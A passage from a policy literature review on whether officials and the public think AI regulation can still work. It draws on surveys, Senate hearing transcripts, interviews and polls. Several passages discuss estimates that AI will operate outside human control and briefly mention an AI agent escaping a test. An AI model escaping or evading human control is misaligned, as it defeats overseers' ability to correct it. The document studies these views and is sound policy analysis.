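The respondents' comments about their colleagues are better evidence of urgency. When IST asked for the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent named speed of response, the most common answer. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Another said that the national security community believes it has time to plan but is slow to do so. If these respondents are right, most officials feel less urgency than they do, so the survey overstates how urgent the matter seems inside government.

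Despite their own sense of urgency, respondents did not generally call for slower AI development. Asked to weigh speed against safety, 38 percent chose a balanced approach, 32 percent favoured safety and 29 percent favoured speed. Respondents also disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical. Waiting for clear evidence looks reasonable to those who expect a warning, but the sceptics have reason to think the evidence could come too late.

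Only 25 people answered IST's optional questions on chemical and biological weapons. Of these, 33 percent said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, and 37 percent expected it to do so within two or three years.

### How much danger they see

The median IST respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. The middle half of the estimates ran from 15 to 75 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher. The estimates vary too widely for the median to represent a shared view. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, but a median of 33 percent does not support that claim.

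Respondents were much less worried about mass deaths. Only 26 percent gave a probability of 10 percent or more to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050, and most thought that human extinction from AI had less than a one percent chance. Respondents could expect a loss of control without expecting millions of deaths, but the size of the difference suggests that some also read "outside human control" more broadly than Bengio and colleagues, who define loss of control as leaving no clear path to regaining it. These respondents might have counted an AI agent that escaped a test and was soon stopped. The survey closed just before the incidents of summer 2026 became public.

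IST also asked what level of catastrophic risk would be worth accepting for the gains from leading in AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's answer with their estimate of the risk. Of the 56 people who gave a concrete answer to both questions, they report that 34 (61 percent) put the risk at or above their own limit. Of those 34, who make up less than a third of the full sample, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit and nine put both in the same range. The report's foreword, by IST's chief executive and a retired general, calls this group "a majority of respondents", but it is a majority only of the 56 who answered both questions concretely.

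Someone could be in this group without thinking a catastrophe was likely. The most common limit, chosen by 35 percent of those who answered that question, was below one percent. For example, a respondent who estimated the risk at two percent and would accept at most half a percent would count as above their limit. Another 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name a limit. The result is evidence that many respondents considered the risk serious, but it does not show whether they thought any measure could reduce it.

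### Which measures they think would work

IST's respondents rated approaches to reducing catastrophic risk on a scale from one (not effective) to five (highly effective), which comes close to measuring response efficacy. They rated model testing and evaluation highest, technical safeguards second, and international coordination lowest.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give two sets of percentages for these ratings. Their list of main results gives 79 percent for testing, 74 percent for technical safeguards, 71 percent for operational governance and 44 percent for international coordination. In the detailed finding, 74 percent rated testing at four or five and 69 percent gave technical safeguards those ratings. They do not explain the difference. The higher figures may leave out people who answered "unsure", since excluding about six or seven percent of respondents would turn 74 into 79 and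 69 into 74. Testing comes first in both sets, so the discrepancy does not affect the ranking.

The high rating for testing should encourage Marta, but it doesn't show that respondents support her bill. They rated testing in general, and may have had in mind anything from a company's own checks to legally required outside testing. Everyone also saw the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top.

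The 42 people who answered the optional cybersecurity questions gave more direct evidence about regulation. When IST asked for the most effective way to regulate AI cyber risks, 93 percent chose some kind of standard: 36 percent chose a combination of federal baselines and sector-specific rules, 31 percent chose sector-specific rules alone, and 26 percent chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. At most three of the 42 could have answered that no regulatory approach would be effective, the option closest to calling regulation futile. However, respondents who chose a standard as the most effective option may still expect it to have only a small effect.

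According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 85 percent of the same group wanted oversight in place before AI systems reached advanced cyber capabilities. Yet 92 percent thought current agents could already find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82 percent thought they matched human experts on specific cyber tasks. These respondents thought the best time for some of the rules had already passed, but nearly all still favoured a standard. They seem to have thought that delay was harmful, but not that it was too late for regulation to help.

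Hatz and colleagues found that the share of local US officials who agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023. Agreement rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, but other events could also have contributed to the increase.

Officials' support for regulation in general grew, but their views of particular policies and particular effects of AI showed no statistically significant change. Across both years, 72 percent of respondents thought that regulation to make deployed AI safe, robust and fair would benefit the country, though support was lower among Republicans. Republicans and Democrats differed sharply over policy but held similar views of most risks, so how seriously officials took the risks cannot account for most of the gap between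 the parties. Republicans may have doubted that the rules would work, distrusted the agencies that would enforce them or objected to government intervention on principle, but the survey questions do not distinguish between these reasons.

In a survey of experts in Europe by Ojanen and colleagues, 80 percent disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards and codes of practice. The panel included few industry representatives, so a broader group might have been less critical.

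### Doubts about institutions

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that respondents widely want guardrails but have "low confidence" that institutions are ready to provide them. Part of the evidence is a question about gaps in defence, where the three most common answers all concerned how institutions work. Respondents chose speed of response most often, followed by legal and regulatory frameworks (48 percent) and coordination between government and companies (38 percent).

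The written answers were more specific. Respondents complained that the government had too few technical experts and relied on the companies that sell it AI. Several also said that it could not test systems independently. Some respondents therefore thought the government was not equipped to carry out the measure that respondents as a group rated most effective. In Marta's calculation, they might give her bill a high figure for reducing the loss but a low chance of enforcement.

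Some respondents also wrote that the government had no process for acting on warning signs, so even if a test showed that a system was slipping out of control, no agreed threshold or procedure would lead to a decision. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their summary that respondents "were clear" about this, but their detailed findings attribute concern about loss of control to "a smaller but insistent group" and do not count how many mentioned the missing process. The criticism is serious and comes from experienced people, but nobody has measured how widely they share it.

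The most pessimistic result comes from the CFR survey. Brandt and Segal report that only 5 percent of its respondents expect domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep up with AI development by 2035. Two years earlier, 81 percent of the European panel said AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving regulatory gaps. Both groups were pessimistic, but the questions and respondents differ too much for the two figures to show a trend.

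A regulator that is always a year behind the newest models may still prevent many accidents. One expert on Ojanen and colleagues' panel disputed that regulation always lags, and argued that its purpose is to set out the values with which new technologies must comply. The rest of the panel also seem to have considered the lag manageable, since only 23 percent included the speed of technology when asked to choose the three most important gaps in the EU's approach. More than half chose the concentration of power in the largest US companies and the threat of regulatory capture.

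The European experts rated how probable and how desirable various developments were, from one (very unlikely or very undesirable) to five (very likely or very desirable). The averages for six of them were:

| Development | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up over ten years | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |
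| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Robust instruments of global AI governance exist by 2030 | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger, more capable models | 2.68 | 3.33 |

The experts were close to neutral on whether the AI Office would become powerful, so they had not ruled this out. Asked what would keep EU regulation up to date, 84 percent rated sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities as important, the highest score of any option. The expert who had dismissed Europe's AI investments as "too little, too late" also wrote that regulation needs "very competent authorities that can both enforce and advise". These answers suggest that the experts thought better-resourced enforcement could make a difference.

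Hatz and colleagues asked local US officials whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position. Just over half said no (52 percent in the paper's summary, 54 percent in its results). In protection motivation theory, this is low self-efficacy. A majority (57 percent) also thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so some may have felt unprepared because they saw no reason to prepare.

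### International agreements

Respondents were more pessimistic about international measures but still wanted them. In the IST survey, international coordination was the only approach that fewer than half reportedly considered effective, and opinions were spread across the whole scale. Even so, 61 percent said the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10 percent opposed this. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that another 14 people chose "Other", mostly to give qualified support, and that some of them doubted whether such agreements could be designed or enforced.

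Someone could hold both views for several reasons. An agreement might be unlikely to succeed but take little effort to attempt. Negotiations could also be useful even if they failed, for example by opening a channel between rival governments. The two questions also covered different subjects, and a person may think that countries can limit particular weapons but not all AI development. Koonin similarly distinguishes narrow agreements from a comprehensive treaty.

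More than 80 percent of CFR's respondents expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. Respondents saw a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding agreement. Brandt and Segal call this "a dim prospect" because relations between the two countries are poor, and add that such a deal would leave out most of the world. Respondents were comparing routes to an agreement, so their choice does not show that they thought a deal was likely.

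Most experts on the European panel wanted global governance of AI, but they were divided on whether it was likely. In the first round, 18 of 21 experts rated a statement describing robust treaties or international bodies for AI by 2030 as desirable or very desirable. Of the 22 who judged its probability, eight thought it unlikely or very unlikely, six thought it likely or very likely, and eight were neutral. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that experts considered global governance and citizen participation "most improbable", but the panel's average probability rating for global governance was close to the middle of the scale, and the panel thought severe restrictions on large models were even less likely.

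A low rating for an international measure is also harder to interpret than one for a domestic law. Respondents may believe that an agreement would do little even if every country obeyed it, or that it would work well but countries would refuse to sign or would cheat. The IST question about effectiveness did not specify whether to assume that countries would comply, so a rating of two out of five for coordination could reflect either belief.

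### What might change the outlook

More than 70 percent of CFR's respondents said that a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change in governance. Brandt and Segal infer from this and the low expectations for institutions that the situation will get worse before it gets better. Their inference goes a little further than the survey question, which was about what would be most likely to bring about change. A respondent could choose an accident without expecting one, or without expecting governments to respond to it well.

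The answer conflicts with the inevitability claim, because people who think an accident would change how governments regulate AI must believe that governments have some choice. Callander's model allows for this, since the industry could lose public sympathy after a visible disaster. But the same belief could encourage delay, because an official who is sure that nothing will pass until after a disaster may see little point in working on a bill now. Winter and Bullock's conditional rules would let legislators agree on a response in advance.

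CFR's respondents were divided over who will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Forty-six percent expected the ability to remain with a few actors, and 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other organisations. Brandt and Segal suggest that the first group expects better AI to keep requiring more computing power, data and money, and that the second expects new techniques or chips to make frontier AI cheaper to build.

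Regulation could be difficult under either forecast. If a few companies keep control, regulators will know whom to inspect, but those companies may be powerful enough to resist. No single company will be as powerful if the ability spreads, but inspectors will have many more developers to find. Respondents' main concerns included regulatory capture, and three-quarters expected non-state actors to gain leverage over governments.

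Large majorities doubt that domestic institutions will keep pace, both among people who expect AI to stay concentrated and among those who don't. This assumes that the same people answered both questions. If all of the 5 percent who expect institutions to keep pace also expect AI to stay concentrated, they would make up only about 11 percent of that group. If they all belonged to the other group, they would make up about 9 percent of it.

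### Whether the doubt is about rules or institutions

For domestic measures, the answers fit doubt about institutions better than a belief that regulation is futile. People who consider regulation futile should rate measures as ineffective and see little value in giving regulators more staff or money, while people who doubt institutions should rate at least some measures highly, predict that governments will be slow and want to strengthen the responsible bodies. IST's respondents rated testing highly but criticised the government's ability to test. The European experts expected regulation to lag and put enforcement resources first. Among the cybersecurity respondents, at most three of 42 said that no regulatory approach would be effective.

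Part of this pattern may come from who agreed to take part. About 32 percent of the people IST invited completed its survey, and 14 percent of those invited joined the European panel. An official who thinks AI regulation is hopeless has little reason to spend 40 minutes answering questions about it, so such officials could be common in government but rare in these samples. Hatz and colleagues' random sampling reduces this problem, but officials could still decline to answer. The researchers also did not ask whether rules would be enforced.

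The surveys provide even less evidence on whether officials think it is too late for some measures to work. IST, Ojanen and colleagues, and Hatz and colleagues did not ask whether a measure would have worked earlier but no longer could. The cybersecurity answers suggest that a small group of specialists did not think it was too late, but they cannot show what ministers or members of Congress believe. In a better survey, the same officials would judge how much one measure, such as mandatory outside testing, would reduce the risk if every developer complied, how likely the government was to enforce it within three years, and whether it would have worked better three years ago.

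Asking officials why they expect institutions to fall short would also help, because existing answers suggest two different problems. Local officials who feel uninformed and practitioners who complain about a lack of technical staff describe a lack of ability, which training and recruitment could reduce. Experts who fear regulatory capture worry that even a capable agency would serve the industry. Hiring more specialists would not solve that problem, and could make it worse if most of them came from the companies the agency oversees.

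## Hearings and interviews: how policymakers reason

Many officials and experts said in surveys that they expect governments to fall behind AI, but researchers rarely asked them why. Policymakers explain their reasoning at greater length in hearings and interviews. At US Senate hearings in 2023, senators who thought nobody could stop AI development went on to ask how to regulate it.

### Six Senate hearings

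In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach analyses six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Three covered general rules for AI, and the others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. In total, 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony.

Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and then grouped passages of about three lines into themes. Her coding drew on Steven Lukes's argument that the powerful can shape what other people see as their own interests, and on Langdon Winner's argument that common assumptions about technology affect how societies govern it. She therefore looked for beliefs that came from industry or from familiar ideas of progress, which makes it less surprising that she found them. She doesn't count how often each belief came up or was disputed, and she doesn't mention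 a second person checking her coding. Her study shows that certain beliefs were present at the hearings, but it is weaker evidence of how far they dominated.

The share of industry witnesses depends on who is counted as industry. Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and gives a figure of ten out of sixteen, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses, only eight of them under the technology industry alone. Three more are listed under both industry and research, and another two used to work in the industry. Counting all of these gives 13 of 21, or 62 percent. Industry was well represented, but a witness's affiliation is a poor guide to what he or she wanted. One of the 13 is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months.

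### Three shared beliefs

The first belief Leach identifies is that AI will bring enormous benefits. She observes that senators tended to drop the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Someone who considers these benefits nearly certain will see more harm in any delay.

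Blumenthal did the same with warnings. At the hearing on 25 July 2023, he told three witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that they were less definite. Bengio replied that it could take a few years or a couple of decades. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected serious biological risks in two or three years but thought that truly autonomous models would take longer. Blumenthal used the shorter estimate to argue for urgent action, so omitting a qualification can strengthen the case for regulation as well as weaken it.

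The second shared belief Leach identifies is that AI is inevitable. The third is what she calls AI nationalism, the view that American companies are building a technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company called Deep Media, warned senators against a Chinese "state-driven approach" and contrasted it with America's historical reliance on markets. Leach links this hands-off position to Senator Amy Klobuchar's phrase "American way of putting things in place". In the full transcript, however, Klobuchar was using national pride to argue for regulation. She wanted Congress to "put in guardrails" and not leave the rules to other countries.

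Leach also finds the industry's testimony contradictory because witnesses presented AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict rules would stall it. Both claims can be true if they concern different places. A witness might believe that somebody will develop advanced AI whatever Congress does, and that American rules would affect whether an American company does it first. That argument still needs evidence that a particular rule would move development abroad.

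### The genie and the pause

Leach traces the inevitability claim from witnesses to senators. She quotes William Dally of NVIDIA, who said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then says that Senator Cory Booker "invokes the same metaphor". But Booker used it first, on 16 May 2023. Dally testified on 12 September, at the hearing transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I*.

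| Date in 2023 | Speaker | View of AI development | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Senator Booker | "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle" | Advice on forming an agency |
| 25 July | Senator Blumenthal | A pause is not "going to happen" | Licences, outside testing and a new agency |
| 12 September | William Dally, NVIDIA | "The AI genie is already out of the bottle" | A balance between security and keeping the US lead |
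| 12 September | Senator Blumenthal | AI will be hard to contain if "this horse" leaves the barn | Licences and an oversight body, soon |

Just before his genie remark, Booker had called it "obviously unacceptable" for Congress to do nothing, according to *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the U.S. Senate's official record of the May hearing. Immediately afterward, he asked the psychologist Gary Marcus how to set up an agency or use existing rules. Marcus answered that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", such as machines that could substantially improve themselves. He judged it too late for some existing systems, but not for those that nobody had built yet.

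Blumenthal made his comment about a pause during a discussion of training American workers. He compared AI to a gold rush in which "there are no rules" and few law enforcers. He was predicting that companies would not stop, and perhaps that nobody would make them. He didn't say whether a pause would reduce the risk, or that no rule could work. Passing a law would change one of the conditions he complained about, the lack of rules.

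Leach infers from the remark that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to conclude that legislation to "slow, or meaningfully shape" AI would not happen. The evidence supports her on slowing AI, since he dismissed a pause and had earlier called AI an "inexorable flow of development". But his opening statement that day contradicts her claim about shaping it. He said he wanted "real laws, enforceable laws", and he proposed licences for companies doing high-risk development, independent testing, and limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare.

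By September, Blumenthal was describing regulation as inevitable. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," he said in an opening statement, which his office published as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. "The only question is how soon and what?" He said the horse was still in the barn, on the same day that Dally said the genie was out of the bottle. Blumenthal's image expresses urgency because it implies that action can still work but will soon become harder.

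### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

A few days before that hearing, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had announced an outline for an AI law. Blumenthal called it the "first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The outline is clear evidence that a legislator can believe AI is unstoppable and still want to regulate it.

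The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), listed in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, proposes an independent licensing body. Companies would need a licence to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To qualify, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control how they handle data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules to reduce regulatory capture. Companies would be liable for certain harms, and victims could sue them directly. Congress would restrict exports of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.

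These proposals go well beyond the voluntary commitments that seven companies had made at the White House that July, which Blumenthal called "unspecific and unenforceable". But the framework contains no pause and no limit on how capable a model may become. It requires testing before deployment without saying what result should prevent a release. Depending on how strict it was, a licensing body might delay a dangerous model or just check that the developer had run its tests. Belief in inevitability may therefore have narrowed the senators' options without stopping them from proposing rules. They might also have left out a pause because they thought it was undesirable or could not win enough votes.

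Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023, but AGORA still listed the framework as a proposal when it collected the text in September 2024. Both sponsors had given other reasons to expect difficulty, so we can't conclude from this that belief in inevitability blocked it.

### Doubts about Congress and its agencies

Hawley mainly doubted that Congress would act. At the July hearing, he said there had been "a lot of talk about doing something about Big Tech and absolutely zero movement" towards passing serious laws, and he asked whether party leaders would be willing to act. He wanted rules that Americans could enforce in court, but he had little confidence that the Senate would vote on them. In Marta's calculation, this doubt lowers the estimated chance of adoption but doesn't change the benefit of the measure.

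At the May hearing, Senator Peter Welch said it was "impossible for Congress to keep up with the speed of technology". He therefore argued for a specialised agency, like those Congress had created for railways and financial markets, because he thought it could respond where legislators could not. Doubts about Congress's ability to regulate AI can thus lead an official to support a new institution rather than give up on regulation.

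Blumenthal was less sure that an agency would be enough. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". He estimated that government regulation had five failures for every success. In July he added that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate, and suggested private lawsuits as a check, since victims could sue even if a well-funded agency chose not to act.

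The companies' power worried both senators, but it did not lead them to give up. Hawley called control of AI by one, two or three corporations "the true nightmare" and said Congress had to prevent it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the July hearing that no government agency could match the money going into AI, which he put at roughly $10 billion a month. He proposed forcing companies to withdraw any system that broke certain rules until they could show that the system would not break them again. This would give companies a strong reason to spend their own money on safety, so the government would not need to match their spending.

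### Whether senators got the idea from industry

Booker made his genie remark before Dally made his, so he did not take the image from Dally. Industry could still have influenced him, because he spoke after Altman at the May hearing and lobbyists could have made the argument to him earlier. The image is also common enough that two people could easily use it independently. Senators may have believed before the hearings began that AI was unstoppable, perhaps because of their experience with social media, which several of them mentioned. They may also have invited witnesses who already shared their views.

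Leach reads Altman's testimony as implying that building very powerful AI is inevitable, though she acknowledges that he never said so outright. Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that society could adjust, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach points out that he left out a third option, not building the system. Her objection is a persuasive criticism of his argument, but it doesn't show where any senator's beliefs came from.

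Altman also told senators that government should license the most capable models and that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. A senator who took his testimony at face value would have heard that development would continue and that regulation was possible. To show that witnesses changed senators' minds, a researcher would need to compare what senators said before and after meeting the witnesses, ideally also tracking similar senators who had not met them. A second coder could also look for statements that contradicted each shared belief, including the calls for licensing.

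### What state committees recommend

*Regulating AI*, the July 2026 study of state policy reports, found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published reports. The reports covered both benefits and risks but gave more weight to benefits across economic sectors. Their discussion of risks was often brief and general.

The study cites research suggesting that regulation aimed at anticipating risks can itself rest on the assumption that adoption is inevitable. For example, a committee that asks how to make a hiring system fair has usually accepted that employers will use one. The study also cites a finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. This may be only because states already concerned about AI do both. Even so, the correlation does not suggest that committees that treat AI as unavoidable discourage all regulation.

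### Confidential interviews about catastrophic risk

People are often franker when their names won't be published. In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people about risks that could ruin or end humanity. They included civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from civil society groups and private companies. All had roles related to AI or biotechnology, but some did not work directly on catastrophic risks. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and took place from late 2019 through 2020, before ChatGPT and partly during the Covid-19 pandemic. They are therefore evidence about catastrophic risk in general, and many of the most specific answers concern disease.

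Nathan and Hyams found participants through trusted contacts and their recommendations. This gave them access to some very senior officials but probably favoured people interested in the subject. They usually say that "several" participants held a view without giving a number, and they don't compare the UK, the EU, the UN and the United States. Their results show which attitudes exist among such people, and they don't claim that the results represent policymakers in general.

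Many participants doubted that existing arrangements could cope. A UN official who led policy on health security said that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". An author of AI policy was unsure what the response to a large international AI crisis would be. In late 2019, a senior government adviser compared pandemic preparation with US security policy before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The adviser expected governments to understand the danger only after a disaster, when it would be too late. CFR's respondents later named a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change in AI governance, and the adviser's comparison shows the danger of relying on one.

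In these comments, "too late" describes what will happen if governments don't prepare. None of the three said preparation was already useless. A survey that recorded only the phrase "too late" would not distinguish a warning to hurry from a reason to give up.

Nathan and Hyams asked about dangers over the next 50 to 100 years, but participants described institutions that struggle to plan for much shorter periods. The same senior adviser said that public health agencies have trouble getting steady funding because governments treat emergencies as unpredictable exceptions. An international civil servant said that bodies such as the World Bank respond to their member states, the 24-hour news cycle and competition from other agencies. Someone who had moved from government research to civil society compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". On this account, an official may neglect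 a distant risk because something else always needs attention first, without judging the risk unimportant or hopeless.

Participants disagreed about who was responsible. The UN health official said that a government's first obligation is to its own citizens, which makes it hard to share scarce supplies in a crisis. The international civil servant thought that companies, investors and development banks often made the real decisions. Others complained that policymakers defer to technical experts on questions of value, while many scientists, in one participant's words, "don't want to be bothered". If officials and scientists each leave decisions to the other, a risk that both groups know about can go unmanaged.

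The UN health official came closest to a judgement of futility, saying that because of "turf battles" within bureaucracies, "no matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work". The official was pessimistic about grand designs but valued standards and codes of conduct, and explained how existing health regulations had gained enough momentum to survive. Another participant, who directed a non-governmental organisation, worried that businesses would move to places with weaker rules. Officials often give this reason for considering AI restrictions futile.

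Many participants nevertheless thought that individuals could make a difference, especially by choosing the right words early. One said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and suggested a drier term from risk management. Another looked forward to being able to use the phrase with a general without seeming like "a doomsday prepper". Protection motivation theory would predict the senior leaders' reaction if they heard about a catastrophe without a workable response. But they may also have doubted the risk or worried about looking foolish, and Nathan and Hyams heard about the reaction only second-hand.

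### Public speech and private accounts

Anyone can check the record of a public hearing. A reader of the May transcript can see that Booker's genie remark led to a question about an agency, and can compare the senators' promises with what Congress later passed. Hearings also show which arguments politicians will defend under their own names. They are less reliable evidence of what politicians expect, because a senator promoting a bill has a reason to sound confident. Blumenthal's "there will be regulation" may have been a sincere forecast or an attempt to persuade companies to negotiate.

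Anonymous participants can admit things that would embarrass them or their colleagues, but readers have to trust both the participant's account and the researcher's selection of quotations. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees described persuading a senior aide to a member of Congress to change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research related to catastrophic risk. The interviewee added that the member did not really care about or understand the issues. A study of the member's speeches would have missed this, along with the aide whose beliefs mattered most.

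## Public opinion polls and survey experiments

Politicians have more reason to attempt an AI law if they think voters want one and would trust it to work. Recent polls suggest that most Americans want their government to do more about AI, but most also doubt that it will regulate AI well. Several research teams have examined whether people with little faith in government are less likely to support AI rules. Others have run experiments to see how people's views change with what they read about AI.

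### Wanting regulation and expecting it

In February and March 2026, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a survey of 1,330 adult citizens. Another 26 percent thought it had done about the right amount, and 8 percent too much. Majorities of Democrats (77 percent), independents (72 percent) and Republicans (53 percent) chose "too little".

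People who expected AI to harm the country were more likely to want more regulation, but many optimists wanted it too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83 percent of those who expected AI to have a very negative impact over the next ten years said there was too little regulation of it, as did 43 percent of those who expected a very positive impact. Support for regulation is therefore a poor measure of how alarmed people are, since some who expect AI to do more good than harm also want stricter rules.

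Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, found that 74 percent thought the government was not doing enough, up from 69 percent in April 2025. The two organisations offered respondents different answer options, so the gap between 65 and 74 percent is probably weak evidence of a difference in opinion.

Most US adults have low expectations of the government's handling of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 percent of 5,119 US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. In May 2026, two-thirds of 2,064 adults thought that government policy certainly or probably would not make sure people use AI appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*.

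If the Annenberg and Gottfried figures applied to the same population, at least 32 percent of Americans (65 + 67 − 100) would want more regulation and also doubt that the government could do it well. The true share is probably higher, because 32 percent is the smallest possible overlap.

Between 2024 and 2026, confidence in AI regulation fell in these polls, while the share of people who thought the government was doing too little rose. The polls therefore give no sign that doubt reduces demand for regulation, although it could in principle, since there is little point in asking for a rule that will fail. The two answers may partly reflect the same complaint, because a person who thinks the government has neglected AI has a reason both to ask for more action and to expect little from it.

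Confidence also seems to depend on who is in office. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, according to the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. By February 2026, under President Trump, Democrats had become the more sceptical group. Many respondents were therefore probably judging the current administration more than the prospects of AI regulation. Democrats were also the group most likely to say that the government had done too little, which again suggests that people can doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and still want it to do more.

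The CBS question is especially hard to interpret. Someone who answers that policy "probably will not" ensure appropriate use may expect Congress to pass nothing, may expect it to pass a law that nobody enforces, or may think that no law could control how millions of people use AI. Only the last reason implies that regulation is futile. The first two reflect doubts about institutions, which surveyed officials and experts shared.

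Politicians could draw opposite conclusions from these results. Some might think voters won't reward a law they expect to fail, while others might see an opportunity to prove voters wrong. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, takes the second view and says either party could benefit if it convinces the public that it has the right approach. The polls alone don't establish either conclusion, because people may want regulation without giving it much weight when they vote.

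### Whether anyone can still control AI

A few survey questions come closer to asking whether control is possible. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 US adults, conducted from May to July 2023. One question was "Do you think that governments have the power to regulate the development of AI?" Respondents could answer no, not sure or yes.

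Bullock and colleagues scored answers of no, not sure and yes as 1, 4 and 7, and report an average of 4.84 with a standard deviation of 2.47. Because only three scores were possible, these figures imply that about 52 percent of respondents thought governments had the power to regulate AI development, 24 percent thought they didn't and 24 percent weren't sure.

The same respondents rated their trust in governments in connection with AI at an average of 3.09 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Many evidently thought that governments could regulate AI but were not confident that they would do it properly. A single question about "confidence in government to regulate AI effectively" would have hidden this difference between fairly high perceived feasibility and low institutional confidence.

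Respondents had less faith in developers. The survey asked whether they trusted that the creators of an AI "can control all current and future versions" of it. The paper reports the same average and standard deviation for this question as for the one about government power, which looks like a copying error. Its combined score for trust in companies is consistent only with an average of about 3.4 for this question, which would mean that the share of respondents who answered no was about 20 percentage points higher than the share who answered yes.

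Respondents also leaned towards slowing AI down. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is strong agreement, support averaged 4.90 for government regulation that slows development and 4.66 for a ban on AI that is smarter than humans. These answers are evidence against a widespread belief that nothing can be done, although people can support a ban they consider unlikely.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses a German telephone survey of 1,506 people, which a polling company conducted that same summer for the government's press office. In the paper's statistical model of the answers, 40 percent of respondents strongly agreed and 30 percent somewhat agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. About 90 percent thought there should be legal requirements for AI.

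In the model, support for legal requirements was about 91 percent among people who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable and 88 percent among those who strongly disagreed. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what would be expected if fear of losing control made people fatalistic. People who fear a future loss of control may think there is still time to prevent it, so this result is weak evidence about people who believe control has already been lost.

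The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a US think tank article, reports that US voters, when asked to choose, leaned towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control. The question only compares two worries, and a voter might worry less about loss of control because it seems preventable or because it seems far-fetched. The American and German questions from 2023 are more direct, but people answered them three years before the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed how much control they think developers have.

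### Do people who trust government want more rules?

Bullock and colleagues tested whether people with more trust in government were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI. They expected this partly because earlier studies had found that people who trust government tend to accept environmental taxes and bans more readily. Their measure of "government trust" averaged answers to three questions. One asked how far respondents trusted governments. The other two concerned perceived feasibility, asking whether governments had the power to regulate AI development and to enforce the rules effectively.

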